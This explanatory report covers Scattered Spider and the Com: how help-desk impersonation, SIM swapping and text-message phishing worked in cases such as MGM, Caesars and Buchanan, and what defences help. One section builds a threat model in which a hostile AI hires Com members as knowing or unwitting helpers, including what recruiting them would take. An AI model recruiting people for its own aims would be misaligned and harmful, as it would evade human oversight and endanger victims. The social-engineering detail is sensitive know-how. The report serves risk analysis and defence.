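# Scattered Spider and the Com: young hackers for hire, and whether a hostile AI could use them

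## Who Scattered Spider and the Com are

Scattered Spider is security firms' name for a changing group of young, mostly English-speaking hackers who break into large companies by deceiving their staff. They steal data, sometimes lock a company out of its computers, and demand money. Their victims include casinos, airlines, British retailers and London's transport authority. The hackers come from the Com, short for the Community, a loose online network spread across many Telegram and Discord chats. The network also includes people who sell assaults and people who sexually abuse children.

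Researchers who worry about AI have a reason to study Scattered Spider and the Com, because an AI system that pursued its own aims against human interests might pay people to do things that require a body or a legal identity. These hackers already do business with strangers over chat, so they are obvious candidates. Whether they would be the most useful helpers a hostile AI could find depends largely on who they are and what they sell.

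### The Com

In July 2025 the FBI published three public notices, one about the Com as a whole and two about parts of it. It described the Com as an international set of interconnected networks, primarily English-speaking. Members are typically 11 to 25 years old, and many are minors. They find recruits on gaming sites and social media, and many newcomers enter through swatting, which is making a hoax emergency call to send armed police to someone's address.

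The FBI estimated that thousands of people identify as current or recent members of the Com. The estimate is rough because it depends on who would call themselves a member, and the bureau didn't explain how it reached the number. Allison Nixon of the security firm Unit 221B, who has tracked English-speaking cybercrime for more than a decade, said in CyberScoop's *FBI alerts tie together threats of cybercrime, physical violence from The Com* that the network had gone through a "population explosion". She found the FBI's assessments consistent with her firm's observations, which supports the picture of growth, but she gave no count of her own.

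The FBI divides the Com into three subsets:

- Hacker Com consists of technically skilled criminals who break into networks, steal cryptocurrency and, according to the FBI, often sell technical services.
- In Real Life Com, or IRL Com, carries out violence to order. The FBI traces it to feuds among SIM swappers, thieves who move a victim's phone number to a device of their own.
- Extortion Com exploits children, mostly girls, through threats to expose or harm them.

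CyberScoop places Scattered Spider in Hacker Com, and describes 764, a network whose alleged leaders face child-exploitation charges, as another offshoot of the Com.

These subsets describe types of crime better than types of people, because members often take part in more than one at once. They also keep contacts in the others in case they need someone's skills. According to the FBI, a teenager may start in IRL Com, befriend hackers, learn to hack from them and then stay active in both groups.

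### A label for changing people

Scattered Spider has no formal membership. The security firm CrowdStrike coined the name, and other firms coined their own for what they saw in their customers' networks. *Scattered Spider* (2023) is a joint advisory from the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. American, British, Canadian and Australian agencies revised it in July 2025, and that version lists the aliases UNC3944, Scatter Swine, Oktapus, Octo Tempest, Storm-0875 and Muddled Libra. The original version of November 2023 had a shorter list that included Starfraud, a name the FBI and CISA later dropped.

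The group has so many names because analysts cluster intrusions that use similar methods, tools and infrastructure, then name the cluster. The UNC in UNC3944 stands for "uncategorized". Police or journalists may identify the people involved later. Two firms may therefore disagree about what belongs to the group, and neither has a membership list to check against.

The journalist Brian Krebs (2025), in *UK Arrests Four in ‘Scattered Spider’ Ransom Group*, called the group "prolific but loosely-affiliated". The FBI describes the Com as similarly loose, with people who share a goal working together, adding others and splintering when it suits them.

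Some organisation does exist, including small crews with stable members. US prosecutors charged five men together over one phishing campaign, and the last of them went to prison in November 2026 (Martin, 2026, *British hacker gets 6 year sentence for $11.6M crypto theft scheme*). Chat channels have administrators, and ShinyHunters, an allied group, has boasted of how well it looks after its "staff and members", lawyers included. But the public evidence does not show a single roster or chain of command lasting from 2022 to 2026.

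CyberScoop's figure of more than 100 businesses attacked since 2022 counts attacks that investigators attribute to the Scattered Spider label, and different people may have carried out the early and late ones. A buyer can't hire Scattered Spider as a group, only a person with a chat handle who has, or claims to have, the skills that made the label famous.

### The basic terms

Most large companies use single sign-on, which gives each employee one login for everything the job requires, from email to the customer database. Because one password then protects so much, companies add multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone or a hardware key. Employees sometimes forget their passwords or lose their phones, so the IT support staff at the help desk can reset a password or register a new phone. Many companies contract this work out.

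Social engineering means gaining access to a system by deceiving people. The FBI and CISA describe Scattered Spider members who call a help desk, pose as an employee, and persuade staff to reset the password and move the second proof of identity to a device the attackers hold. Members also call employees and pose as IT support. Both are forms of voice phishing when done by phone. After a reset, the login system works as designed but lets in the wrong person. Single sign-on increases the damage because one hijacked account may give access to a dozen systems.

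Once inside, the attackers have two main ways to make money from their access. They can use ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files, and demand payment for the key. They can also use data extortion, in which they copy confidential data and threaten to publish it unless the victim pays, usually on a "leak site" set up for the purpose. The FBI and CISA found that Scattered Spider sometimes used data extortion alone and sometimes stole the data first and then encrypted the systems.

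Scattered Spider has usually used other groups' ransomware. Gangs such as ALPHV/BlackCat and DragonForce lend their software to affiliates, who break into the victims' systems and give the gang part of the ransom.

### From LAPSUS$ to the copycats

The three main groups in this history, LAPSUS$, Scattered Spider and ShinyHunters, drew members from many of the same Com chat channels, according to *Meet Rey, the Admin of ‘Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters’* (Krebs, 2025). Their history runs roughly as follows.

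- 2020: ShinyHunters appears on criminal forums as a seller and leaker of stolen databases, in May by the dating in Sophos' *GOLD CRYSTAL*, a profile that uses the security firm's own name for the group.
- 2021 and 2022: LAPSUS$, a crew that included British teenagers, steals source code from large technology companies and taunts them in public.
- 2022: The intrusions that analysts file under Scattered Spider begin.
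- May 2025: People from the three groups, soon to call themselves Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters, start a voice-phishing campaign against companies that keep customer records with the software firm Salesforce. They later threaten about three dozen companies with publication.
- November 2025: The alliance announces ransomware of its own, ShinySp1d3r. The member who releases it is an administrator with the handle Rey.
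- July 2026: Two young men who pleaded guilty to the 2024 attack on Transport for London receive prison sentences, as Fadilpašić (2026), in *Teenage TfL hackers sentenced to years in prison following Scattered Spider attacks*, reported.
- Mid-September 2026: Dutch police arrest Pepijn van der Stap, a convicted hacker, on suspicion of aiding ShinyHunters. Within days, according to Krebs (2026), in *Dutch Police Arrest ‘Reformed’ Hacker in Shiny Hunters Investigation*, the remaining members steal personnel data from the FBI's own recruitment site.
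- 28 September 2026: Authorities in Jordan detain Rey, by then 17. The date is the one that Greig (2026), in *Alleged ShinyHunters member reportedly detained in Jordan, assisting law enforcement*, took from Reuters; other accounts put it a day or more later.
- 9 October 2026: The FBI announces the arrest of another suspected co-conspirator. Court documents point to a 54-year-old Canadian security executive, as Muncaster (2026), in *Net Closes Around ShinyHunters with Another FBI Arrest*, reported. He faces extortion charges and no court has convicted him.
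- 23 November 2026: A new leak site opens under the ShinyHunters name.

The allegations against van der Stap and Rey are likewise unproven.

Sources disagree about how far this is one group's history. Cal OES's *ShinyHunters Compromise of Canvas LMS* (2026), a bulletin from California's emergency-services office, uses ShinyHunters and Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters as two names for the same collective. MITRE's *ShinyHunters* (2026), an entry in a widely used public catalogue of hacking groups, treats ShinyHunters as a separate group whose members have reportedly run joint operations with others. Marchive's *Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters* (2026), an article in the French trade press, goes further and describes Rey as the leader of a crew that was trying to appropriate the ShinyHunters brand.

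MITRE's version fits the evidence best. The people overlap and their collaboration is well documented, but the quarrel over the name makes sense only if they did not already share it. Greig, citing Krebs, described an alleged power struggle between Rey and van der Stap for control of the operation. Krebs (2026), in *ShinyHunters Extorted Boeing Spin-off Prior to Arrests*, reported that Rey took over the brand immediately after the Dutch arrest.

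Hackers kept using the ShinyHunters name after the arrests. ShinyHunters had already survived forum seizures and the conviction of its founders, as Sekoia's *Gotta Breach 'Em All! The Journey Of ShinyHunters* recounts. In the autumn of 2026, several parties claimed the name at once. One crew of telephone callers seems to have dropped it. Okta, which supplies single sign-on, connected callers who had once worked under the ShinyHunters name to a new leak site called INCEPTION. It was still unconfirmed who ran the site when The Hacker News published *Okta Links ShinyHunters-Associated Vishing Group to New INCEPTION Data Leak Site* (2026).

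The leak site that opened on 23 November is a harder case. Two days later, Ofonagoro (2026), in *ShinyHunters Return Claim Surfaces on New Leak Site*, still called ShinyHunters' return unverified. On 3 December the security firm Cyble judged the return genuine. Its reasoning, summarised in ThreatRoundup's *Cyble Sorts the Real ShinyHunters From the Copycats* (2026), rests largely on cryptographic signatures. The people behind the site signed messages with keys that date from 2020 and pointed to a forum account of the same age. Two rival claimants had no such keys or account, and they shared contact details despite feuding in public.

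This is decent evidence that the claimants hold the old keys, but weaker evidence that they are the original members, because someone else could have obtained the key files. The returning group itself regards one of its former signing keys as compromised.

### Hireable, hostile, knowing, unwitting

Many criminals pick their own targets and keep the proceeds rather than working for hire. A criminal is hireable if they have a skill for sale, the skill has a price, a buyer can reach them, and they do the work once hired.

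The Com meets the first three conditions at least in part. The FBI reports that Hacker Com members sell technical services and that IRL Com groups post a price for each act of violence. People also offer swatting through messaging apps and social media, often for cryptocurrency. The hackers also seem to work for one another. In *ShinyHunters Calling*, the security analyst Büyükkaya (2025) judged it very likely that ShinyHunters relied on people from Scattered Spider and the wider Com to make its calls. This is one firm's inference, and it doesn't establish whether the callers worked for a fee or as partners who took a share of the ransom. The difference matters because an outside buyer who wanted something other than a ransom could not attract them with a share of it and would have to pay up front.

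Delivery is the hardest condition for a buyer to check. In October and November 2026, one of the ShinyHunters impostors advertised what it said were 335.9 million records from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, along with data from banks and government agencies. Cyble found that the listings were mostly old breaches, reposted without proof. Anyone who paid because they trusted the ShinyHunters name would probably have got very little for their money.

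A hostile AI is an AI system that pursues its own aims against human interests. This definition excludes the AI tools that criminals already use. For example, MITRE records that ShinyHunters used Bland AI, a commercial product for automated phone conversations, to prepare dialogue for voice phishing. People chose the victim and kept the money, and the software did a task for them. A hostile AI would instead choose the task itself, and a person would carry it out.

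Such a person could help a hostile AI as a knowing ally, who understands what it is, or as an unwitting helper, who does paid work for it while believing the employer is human. An unwitting helper may still know that the job is a crime, as when somebody accepts cryptocurrency to talk a help desk into resetting a password and thinks the client is a rival gang. A helper who learns that the client is a hostile AI and carries on becomes a knowing ally.

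To recruit an unwitting helper, the AI needs money and a believable story. To recruit a knowing ally, it needs to offer a reason to help that still holds once the person knows the employer is an AI. Such an ally is conceivable, because the FBI lists ideology and notoriety as well as money among the motives in the Com. Both kinds of helper are a risk to secrecy. An unwitting helper could reveal little about the employer beyond messages and payments, but a knowing ally could tell the police they were looking for an AI. The AI couldn't count on people in these circles to stay loyal after an arrest. Rey was reportedly cooperating with the FBI within a week of being detained.

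## SIM swapping and text-message phishing

The five men whom US courts have sentenced over Scattered Spider's early phishing campaign sent text messages that led company employees to fake login pages, and also took over the phone numbers of people who owned cryptocurrency. Both methods work because many companies accept a short code, usually sent to a phone, as proof of identity.

### Why a phone number counts as identification

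Phone companies created phone numbers to route calls. When websites adopted multi-factor authentication, they also began using the numbers to check who was logging in. Almost every customer already carried a phone, so a bank or an email provider could text a one-time code without handing out equipment. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) describes mobile carriers as "pivotal" to that change. The Board, a panel of US officials and private-sector experts that investigated major hacking incidents, added that text messaging was not designed to carry such secrets.

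Many services also let customers reset a forgotten password with a link or code sent to their phone. Someone who receives the victim's messages can therefore set a new password and also supply the login code meant to protect the account if the password is stolen.

A record at the carrier determines which phone receives those messages. It links the number to a SIM, the card or built-in chip that identifies a subscriber to the network, and the carrier changes it whenever a customer loses a phone or buys a new one. A bank that texts a code after a fraudulent change sees nothing wrong, because it has sent the code to the right number.

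### How a SIM swap works

A SIM swap is normally a routine service, but it becomes a crime when someone other than the subscriber gets the carrier to make it. The attacker first collects the victim's name, number and account details. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, LAPSUS$ got these partly by hijacking the accounts of carriers' employees and contractors, and partly by sending fake emergency disclosure requests. Police use real requests to get customer data without a court order when a life is at risk.

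Before moving a number, the carrier's employee should confirm that the request comes from the account holder. Checks that rely on personal details are weak because criminals can find those details in stolen data. EPIC, an American privacy group, pointed out in a filing to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, that most major US carriers have had data breaches.

EPIC told the FCC that a complicit or deceived carrier employee typically makes the swap possible. EPIC campaigns for tighter rules, but the Board heard similar accounts in its interviews, of attackers tricking, bribing and coercing staff in shops and call centres. One security researcher described shop workers who performed swaps for as little as $500 to $1,000. LAPSUS$ advertised up to $20,000 a week for such work, though the advertisement doesn't show that anyone received that much. Carriers' shops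 tend to pay low wages and do little vetting of staff, and some of their employees are minors.

Attackers can also swap a SIM without an employee's cooperation, by using a stolen staff login or a tablet taken from a shop to enter the change in the carrier's customer system. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) relayed prosecutors' account of a Telegram group that phished employees of major American and British carriers for this access and sold number redirection as a service. A SIM swap is a safer purchase from a stranger than a database, which may turn out to be years old, because the buyer can quickly see whether the victim's calls and codes are arriving.

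Once the new SIM is active, the victim's phone loses its connection, which looks at first like an ordinary network fault. The attacker often targets the victim's email account first, because other services send password resets there, and then whatever account holds money. Codes arrive within seconds of a request, so a prepared attacker can finish before the victim reaches the carrier. A bank may be able to stop or reverse a payment, but nobody can recall a confirmed cryptocurrency transfer. The Board also cited reports that SIM swappers had taken over social media accounts to extort the owners, in some cases sexually.

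Carriers could refuse more requests, but they would risk turning away honest customers who have lost their identity documents, are traveling abroad or are fleeing a violent partner. The Board accepted this as a constraint. It also reported that extra safeguards defeated LAPSUS$'s attempts to take over phone accounts associated with FBI and Defense Department personnel.

### The phishing campaign of 2022

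*0ktapus campaign*, by the Singapore-based security firm Group-IB, dates the text-message phishing to at least March 2022. Group-IB chose the name because the attackers imitated the login pages of Okta, whose single sign-on service many of the target companies used.

An employee received a text message linking to a copy of the company's login page. The page asked for a username and password, then for the one-time code, and the software behind it forwarded everything to a Telegram channel. This version gave the attackers no way to interact with a victim live, so they had to use each code before it expired. Group-IB concluded that they were most likely watching continuously for new entries. Its analysts also found that, after collecting the code, the page made the browser download a remote-control program for computers, which was useless on the phones that had received the texts. They took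 this mistake as a possible sign of inexperience.

This unpolished kit collected 9,931 sets of login details and 5,441 one-time codes. From the same data, Group-IB identified 136 victim organisations, 114 of them in the United States, which is the source of the widely repeated figure of more than 130. Group-IB was counting organisations whose employees had given up login details, so KrebsOnSecurity probably overstates the outcome when it describes intrusions and data thefts at more than 130 organisations, including the password manager LastPass and the delivery company DoorDash.

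A stolen login doesn't always get an attacker in. SecurityWeek reported that some employees of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, fell for the messages, but the attackers got no further because Cloudflare also required a physical security key. The count of organisations could be too low, because about two-thirds of the stolen records contained no company email address and Group-IB couldn't tell where those people worked.

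The attackers' choice of targets helps to explain the thefts that followed, because a thief with a list of cryptocurrency customers knows whose phone numbers are worth stealing. The attackers went after mobile carriers first, and Group-IB thought they might have collected other targets' phone numbers there. Later victims included firms that hold customer lists for other businesses. The attackers took personal information connected to cryptocurrency accounts, reportedly including names, addresses and phone numbers, from Klaviyo, a marketing company. They also went after cryptocurrency companies' data at Mailchimp, which sends bulk email.

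The breach of Twilio, which verifies phone numbers for other companies, affected 1,900 users of the messaging app Signal. SecurityWeek reported that the attackers tried to register those users' numbers on new devices. To the victim, this would resemble a SIM swap, although no carrier had transferred the number. Group-IB could not establish whether the attackers had planned the whole series of attacks in advance or improvised at each step.

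### The Buchanan case

Tyler Buchanan, of Dundee, Scotland, has admitted to a scheme that combined SIM swapping with text-message phishing. The U.S. Department of Justice's April 2026 press release, *British National Pleads Guilty to Hacking into Companies*, describes what he agreed to in his plea.

From September 2021 to April 2023, Buchanan and others sent hundreds of text messages to company employees. The messages appeared to come from the employer or from a contractor that handled its IT or support work. They linked to fake login pages, and the stolen logins went to a Telegram channel that Buchanan ran with another conspirator. The group defrauded at least a dozen companies this way and copied confidential files, some of which contained names, email addresses and phone numbers.

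The conspirators used this information to find people who held cryptocurrency. They broke into those people's online accounts and moved their phone numbers to devices the conspirators controlled, which then received the security codes. In April 2023, a device at Buchanan's home held the names and addresses of many victims, along with a text file containing one victim's login details and seed phrases. A seed phrase is a list of words that restores a cryptocurrency wallet on any device, so anyone who has it controls the money.

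Buchanan admitted in his plea that the scheme took at least $8 million. At his sentencing on 17 November 2026, the total was over $11.6 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *British National Sentenced to 6 Years in Federal Prison* (2026). A restitution hearing is scheduled for 11 December. By the department's account, the conspirators used the companies mainly as a source of information and took the money from private individuals. The conspiracy ended five months before the casino attacks of September 2023, which are not part of the case.

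Noah Urban, a co-conspirator from Palm Coast, Florida, pleaded guilty in two federal cases, one in Florida and one in California, CyberScoop reported. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Palm Coast Hacker Sentenced To 10 Years In Prison* places his cryptocurrency thefts between August 2022 and March 2023. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), Florida prosecutors said five victims lost at least $800,000 to SIM swapping, an average of at least $160,000 each. The court ordered Urban to forfeit about $4.8 million in assets and pay $13 million in restitution, sums that presumably also reflect the California case.

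### What the Cyber Safety Review Board concluded

LAPSUS$ had eight to ten known members in April 2022, mainly in Britain and Brazil. The Cyber Safety Review Board gathered information from nearly 40 organisations and individuals to find out how such a small group had broken into well-defended companies. The group bought stolen passwords, deceived or paid employees, and reached large companies through the contractors that did their support work. The board found no sign that the group had used previously unknown software flaws.

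The Board concluded that the common forms of multi-factor authentication, especially codes sent by text or voice call, no longer protect most organisations or consumers well enough. Companies whose employees logged in with an app or a hardware token resisted attacks better, and hardware keys built to the FIDO2 standard worked best. These keys answer a cryptographic challenge tied to the address of the genuine website. An employee who lands on a copied page has no code to type in, and nothing the key produces there would work on the real site.

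The findings are limited because the Board relied mostly on companies that volunteered information, and some known victims declined to take part. The Board also did not try to determine which group carried out which attack, and it studied several groups besides LAPSUS$, including the one behind the 0ktapus phishing. Its conclusions therefore describe a type of attacker, which makes them more applicable to the Com than conclusions about a single group would be.

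The Board wanted carriers to put the kind of controls on SIM swaps that banks put on sensitive transactions. Customers should be able to lock a number so that neither a shop nor a support contractor can move it. Only trained and trusted employees should be able to swap a SIM, and only after logging in with something like a hardware key. If a customer lacked good identification, the carrier could wait up to 24 hours while alerting the account holder, or photograph the person requesting the swap. The Board also urged carriers to wipe stolen shop tablets remotely and to consider dropping dealers that did nothing about fraudulent swaps. It wanted the FCC and the Federal Trade Commission to require regular reports on fraudulent swaps and to penalise lax controls.

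### Losses and defences since 2023

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which has the most recent US figures, lists 971 complaints of SIM swapping in 2025, with reported losses of $17,366,758, or about $17,900 per complaint. Those losses were less than 0.1 per cent of the nearly $20.9 billion reported to the bureau's internet crime centre that year. The Board had called fraudulent swaps relatively infrequent but potentially very damaging, and the losses of Urban's five Florida victims fit that description.

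The true total is probably higher, because the FBI figures cover only people who complained to the centre, and a theft that began with a stolen phone number may be recorded under another category, such as identity theft. Over 19 months, Buchanan's group alone took about two-thirds of the amount that all SIM-swap victims reported losing in 2025.

American regulators took up part of the Board's advice. In December 2023 the FCC (2023) warned carriers of their obligations to protect customers against SIM swaps and port-out scams, in which a criminal moves the victim's number to a different carrier. The FCC also drew up rules that, according to Thomson Reuters, would require carriers to authenticate customers securely before a SIM change, for example with an account PIN, and would forbid them to rely on birthdates or Social Security numbers. Carriers would also have to notify the customer immediately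 of any request to change the SIM, and of failed attempts to pass the check.

The ban on personal details would hinder impostors. It would do less to stop a bribed employee, who can falsely report that the check succeeded, although the notice might still alert a customer who reads it in time. AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon now also offer a lock against SIM changes, but it helps only customers who turn it on.

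A company that replaces texted codes with codes from an app no longer depends on the carrier, but its employees can still type those codes into a fake page. TechRadar's *Massive identity theft campaign targeting Okta single sign-on* describes a later campaign by Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters against around 100 large companies. The attackers combined phone calls with a live control panel that captured passwords and codes as employees entered them, which the 2022 kit could not do. Researchers had not confirmed any breaches when TechRadar published the article. Hardware keys should defeat these pages for the same reason they stopped the attackers at Cloudflare, but they don't help if a caller can talk the help desk into a reset.

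## Help-desk impersonation and the 2023 casino breaches

A hardware key protects an account, but if the owner loses the key, the help desk has to restore access without it. The agent can't insist on the usual proof of identity, because the owner no longer has it.

The agent asks questions instead, and an outsider can often find the answers. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, has followed Scattered Spider for years. It concluded in *From Help Desk to Hypervisor* (2025) that the core weakness is a reset process without a strong identity check based on something one person can't give to another. An employee number or a manager's name doesn't qualify, because anyone who knows it can use it.

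Help desks also handle many honest calls, and an impostor's call has to pass for one of them. The Stack found a 2018 interview, given five years before attackers broke into MGM Resorts, in which the company's then head of security operations called password resets its biggest challenge in introducing Okta's login system. Employees kept forgetting their passwords, so MGM put reset instructions on the login page in big letters.

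An agent at an outsourced help desk is unlikely to recognise an employee's voice. The most detailed public account of such a desk comes from a lawsuit, so its claims are still allegations. Clorox, the American bleach maker, sued its contractor Cognizant in July 2025 over a 2023 breach that Clorox attributes to Scattered Spider. According to Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025), Clorox had told agents to send anyone who wanted a new password to a self-service reset tool that verified employees, and never to reset a login without authenticating the caller. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) quotes partial transcripts in which the caller mentions having no password and the agent offers to provide one.

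Clorox puts the damage at $380 million, about $50 million of it for repairs and the rest for products it couldn't ship. Cognizant replied that it was hired for a narrow help-desk service, performed it reasonably, and did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. In March 2026 a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit proceed, as Atkins (2026) reported in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*. The judge did not decide whether Clorox's account of the calls is right.

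### The stages of an attack

The July 2025 advisory from the FBI, CISA and their foreign partners describes an intrusion from start to finish, from researching an employee to encrypting the company's servers. A defender has some chance of stopping it at each stage, but that chance varies considerably.

The attackers begin by choosing employees with elevated access, whose roles they work out from business-to-business websites, social media and leaked databases. Sometimes they also buy stolen passwords on criminal markets. A company can do little to prevent this research because most of the material is outside its systems. But it can stop accepting such details as proof of identity, since any caller may know them.

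The attackers then call, usually several times. They first try to learn what the help desk requires for a reset. Next they phone both employees and the help desk to collect those details, and only then ask for the reset. Because a single agent sees only one ordinary enquiry, a help desk is more likely to notice that someone is preparing an attack if it logs every enquiry about an employee's account, including those that led to no action.

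The attackers need only one help-desk agent to agree to the reset, and they can call again if the first refuses. The call is the best place to stop the attack, because afterwards the attackers are using a valid employee account. An automatic message telling the real employee about the change gives the company a second chance to stop them, if the employee reads it quickly.

To widen their access beyond the first account, the attackers register their own login devices and install commercial remote-control programs. IT departments use such programs every day, so security software may not flag them. The attackers also search internal documents for stored passwords and information about backups. Mandiant describes attackers who use what they find to call the help desk again, posing as a named administrator. The second impersonation is more convincing because the caller now knows internal details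 about the company. Companies can block remote-control programs they haven't approved, and treat any password reset on a top administrator's account as an emergency until someone has explained it.

The attackers also read the victim's email and chat to see whether anyone has noticed them. According to the FBI and CISA, they frequently join the calls where the security team is discussing how to remove them. Responders therefore need a way to talk that doesn't depend on the company's own logins.

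The attackers can steal data very quickly. In many cases they look for the company's account with Snowflake, a cloud service that stores large databases, and they often run thousands of queries at once. An alarm on unusual volumes of data helps only if someone is ready to cut off the account. If the attackers encrypt the company's systems, they do so last. Recent attacks have hit the machines that host a company's virtual servers, which can disable many systems at once. The company can rebuild from tested backups that the attackers can't reach over the network, but backups can't undo the data theft.

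### Caesars

The first contact is better established at Caesars Entertainment than at MGM, because Caesars described it to regulators. Caesars Entertainment's *Form 8-K* (2023), a filing with the US securities regulator dated 14 September, attributes the intrusion to a social engineering attack on an outsourced IT support vendor. The filing doesn't name the vendor or explain how the attackers deceived it. A help-desk call fits that description, but the filing doesn't mention one.

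The attackers entered Caesars' network on 18 August 2023, according to the company's notice to the Office of the Maine Attorney General. In *Notice of Data Security Incident*, a letter to Maryland, the company's lawyer, Kim (2023), wrote that Caesars noticed suspicious activity the next day and quickly activated its response procedures. Yet according to the Maine notice, data began to leave the network on or about 23 August, four days after that discovery. Neither document explains why the response didn't prevent the theft, and the attackers may have had access that the first clean-up missed.

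On 7 September Caesars determined that the hackers had copied its loyalty-programme database, which held driver's licence or Social Security numbers for many members. The database covered about 882,000 residents in Maryland alone, roughly one in seven people in the state. The company's casinos, hotels and online gambling continued without disruption.

Caesars said in the filing that it had "taken steps to ensure that the stolen data is deleted", but that it couldn't guarantee the result. The filing does not mention a ransom. That week, SiliconANGLE (2023) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the hackers had demanded $30 million and received about half.

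Better evidence came later from an FBI agent's request to seize cryptocurrency, described in Court Watch's *How the FBI Tracked Down the $15 Million Caesars Casino Ransom*. The request calls the company "Victim A", but the reporters identified it as Caesars from the date of the attack and the sums involved. The request records a demand for $30 million and a negotiated payment of around $15 million. The ransom payment is therefore fairly well established, although Caesars has not confirmed it in its filings.

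Whoever held the money left much of it untouched until 19 January 2024, then sent 402 bitcoin through a service that exchanges one cryptocurrency for another. The same day, the FBI contacted the company behind the service, which froze about 278 bitcoin, worth roughly $11.8 million at the time. The other 125, worth just over $5 million, had already been moved. A second firm later froze about $690,000 more. The freezes did not reverse the original payment, and the FBI could act only because the holders passed the money through businesses willing to cooperate.

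### MGM

MGM did not say in its filings how the attackers got in. In the best-known account, they found an employee on LinkedIn and got in with one ten-minute phone call to the help desk. Engadget's *Hackers claim it only took a 10-minute phone call to shut down* took this from a post by vx-underground, an online archive of malicious software, which attributed it to ALPHV, the gang whose ransomware the attackers used.

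Two days after that post, ALPHV published a statement denying that it had previously claimed the attack or spoken to anyone about it. Dissent (2023), in *AlphV responds to MGM incident and sloppy reporting*, judged the LinkedIn story "unconfirmed and possibly refuted". The denial isn't conclusive either, because ALPHV may not have known everything its affiliates told outsiders. Krebs later reported, citing unnamed sources, that a member of Scattered Spider had given anonymous interviews to the media. The same sources alleged that this member, whom British police arrested in 2025 over attacks on retailers, had taken part in the MGM intrusion.

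Okta is a more reliable source, though less specific. On 1 September 2023, a week before the date ALPHV gives for entering MGM's network, Okta's *Cross-Tenant Impersonation* (2023) warned of callers who were persuading service desks to reset all multi-factor authentication on customers' most powerful accounts. Whoever controls one of these "Super Administrator" accounts can change how everyone else in the company logs in. The warning was based on activity between 29 July and 19 August, a period that includes the intrusion at Caesars. Later that month, Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, told Reuters that MGM and Caesars were among five clients the group had hit. According to Computer Weekly's *Okta confirms link to cyber attacks on Las Vegas casinos*, Bradbury described a consistent pattern of deceived help desks. It is therefore likely that someone deceived MGM's help desk, but there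 is no comparable evidence for the ten-minute figure.

The account of what happened inside the network also comes largely from ALPHV. The gang said it got in on Friday 8 September. On Sunday MGM's staff discovered the intruders and began taking systems offline, and on Monday the attackers encrypted more than 100 of the machines that host virtual servers. A cybersecurity executive warned in Computer Weekly that the gang's statement, which is full of insults aimed at MGM, might be part of a pressure campaign against the company. But MGM Resorts (2023) confirmed to investors in October that it had shut down its own systems. It said it did so to protect customer information, and that the shutdown had caused disruption.

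Guests found slot machines dark, and Fortune (2023) also reported complaints about hotel rooms. MGM stopped taking reservations and processing credit cards through its usual systems. About a week later, card payments were working again, but mobile check-in and digital room keys were not. On 20 September, ten days after the shutdown, MGM announced that all its US hotels and casinos were operating normally, according to The Independent's *Normal operations return to MGM Resorts 10 days after cyberattack* (2023). Some customer systems took longer, and in its October filing MGM still expected to restore the last of them within days.

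MGM estimated that the breach reduced operating earnings, before items such as interest, tax and rent, by about $100 million at its Las Vegas Strip and regional properties. It also spent less than $10 million on consultants, lawyers and other advisers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that occupancy in September was 88 per cent, down from 93 per cent a year earlier, and that the chief financial officer attributed much of the loss to cancelled rooms. The company expected its insurance to cover the financial impact.

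The attackers also obtained customer data on 11 September, though MGM Resorts did not discover this until around 29 September, according to its *Notice of Data Breach* (2023). The data included the names, birth dates and driver's licence numbers of people who had dealt with MGM before March 2019, and the Social Security or passport numbers of a limited number of them.

MGM refused to pay, according to Court Watch. Its $100 million in costs and the $15 million ransom from Caesars don't show that paying was cheaper, because the two companies faced different situations. Caesars never lost the use of its casinos and apparently paid to keep data from circulating. MGM's disruption began when it decided to shut systems down, and a ransom could not have undone the days already lost. Caesars also had other costs, which its filing did not total. Both companies could afford the episode, and S&P Global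 Ratings (2023) left their credit ratings unchanged.

### What the caller needs

Scattered Spider's core tactics do not rely on software exploits, according to Mandiant, so a company that installs every security update is still just as vulnerable to a phone call. Someone posing as an employee of an American casino has to sound like one, which required fluent English until AI-generated voices improved. The caller also has to know what a locked-out employee would plausibly ask for, which manager to name and how a help-desk agent is likely to respond.

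Attackers also need nerve. Mandiant describes callers who build rapport with help-desk agents or intimidate them, and sitting in on a victim's meeting about the intrusion takes composure. The attackers must also work quickly, because the real employee may try to log in at any moment and find the account changed.

It is harder to judge how much talent these calls take. Maxie Reynolds, a social engineering specialist with no part in the Clorox case, told Reuters that the hackers there "just tried what typically works". Reynolds wanted to see the full transcripts, but added that if the callers only had to ask, it was negligence rather than social engineering. The calls that become public are also mostly the ones that worked. An attacker who can keep calling until a careless agent answers may succeed with modest powers of persuasion.

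The rest of the intrusion requires technical skill. Okta found that the people who attacked its customers appeared to have passwords already, or some way of tampering with the login process, before they called the help desk. It described their movements afterwards as novel. ALPHV claimed top-level control of both MGM's Okta system and its Microsoft cloud. Even if ALPHV exaggerated, the work required someone who understood how a large company administers its network. Different people can do the calling and the technical work, so a client who could already do the technical part would need to hire only the caller.

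### Defences

The joint advisory recommends phishing-resistant logins, such as hardware keys, for as many services as possible. These defeat fake login pages, as well as attacks that send an employee repeated approval requests until one is accepted. A help desk can undo this protection by replacing a missing key with a phone app, so Okta advises customers to use phishing-resistant methods for enrolling devices and recovering accounts as well as for logging in.

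The simplest way to check a caller is to hang up and ring back on a number already in the company's records. An impostor who can answer every security question would still need access to that number. However, the FBI and CISA report that Scattered Spider's members carry out SIM swaps before they call. Ringing back a stolen mobile number would reach the thief and make the request look more genuine. Calling a desk line instead, or adding a second check, reduces that risk.

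Okta recommends that help desks verify people visually. An earlier version of its advice, reproduced by The Stack, also called for the employee's line manager to approve a reset. The manager knows the employee and can ask whether they have lost their phone. For the most powerful accounts, Mandiant recommends banning telephone resets and requiring the administrator to appear in person or pass an equally strict check.

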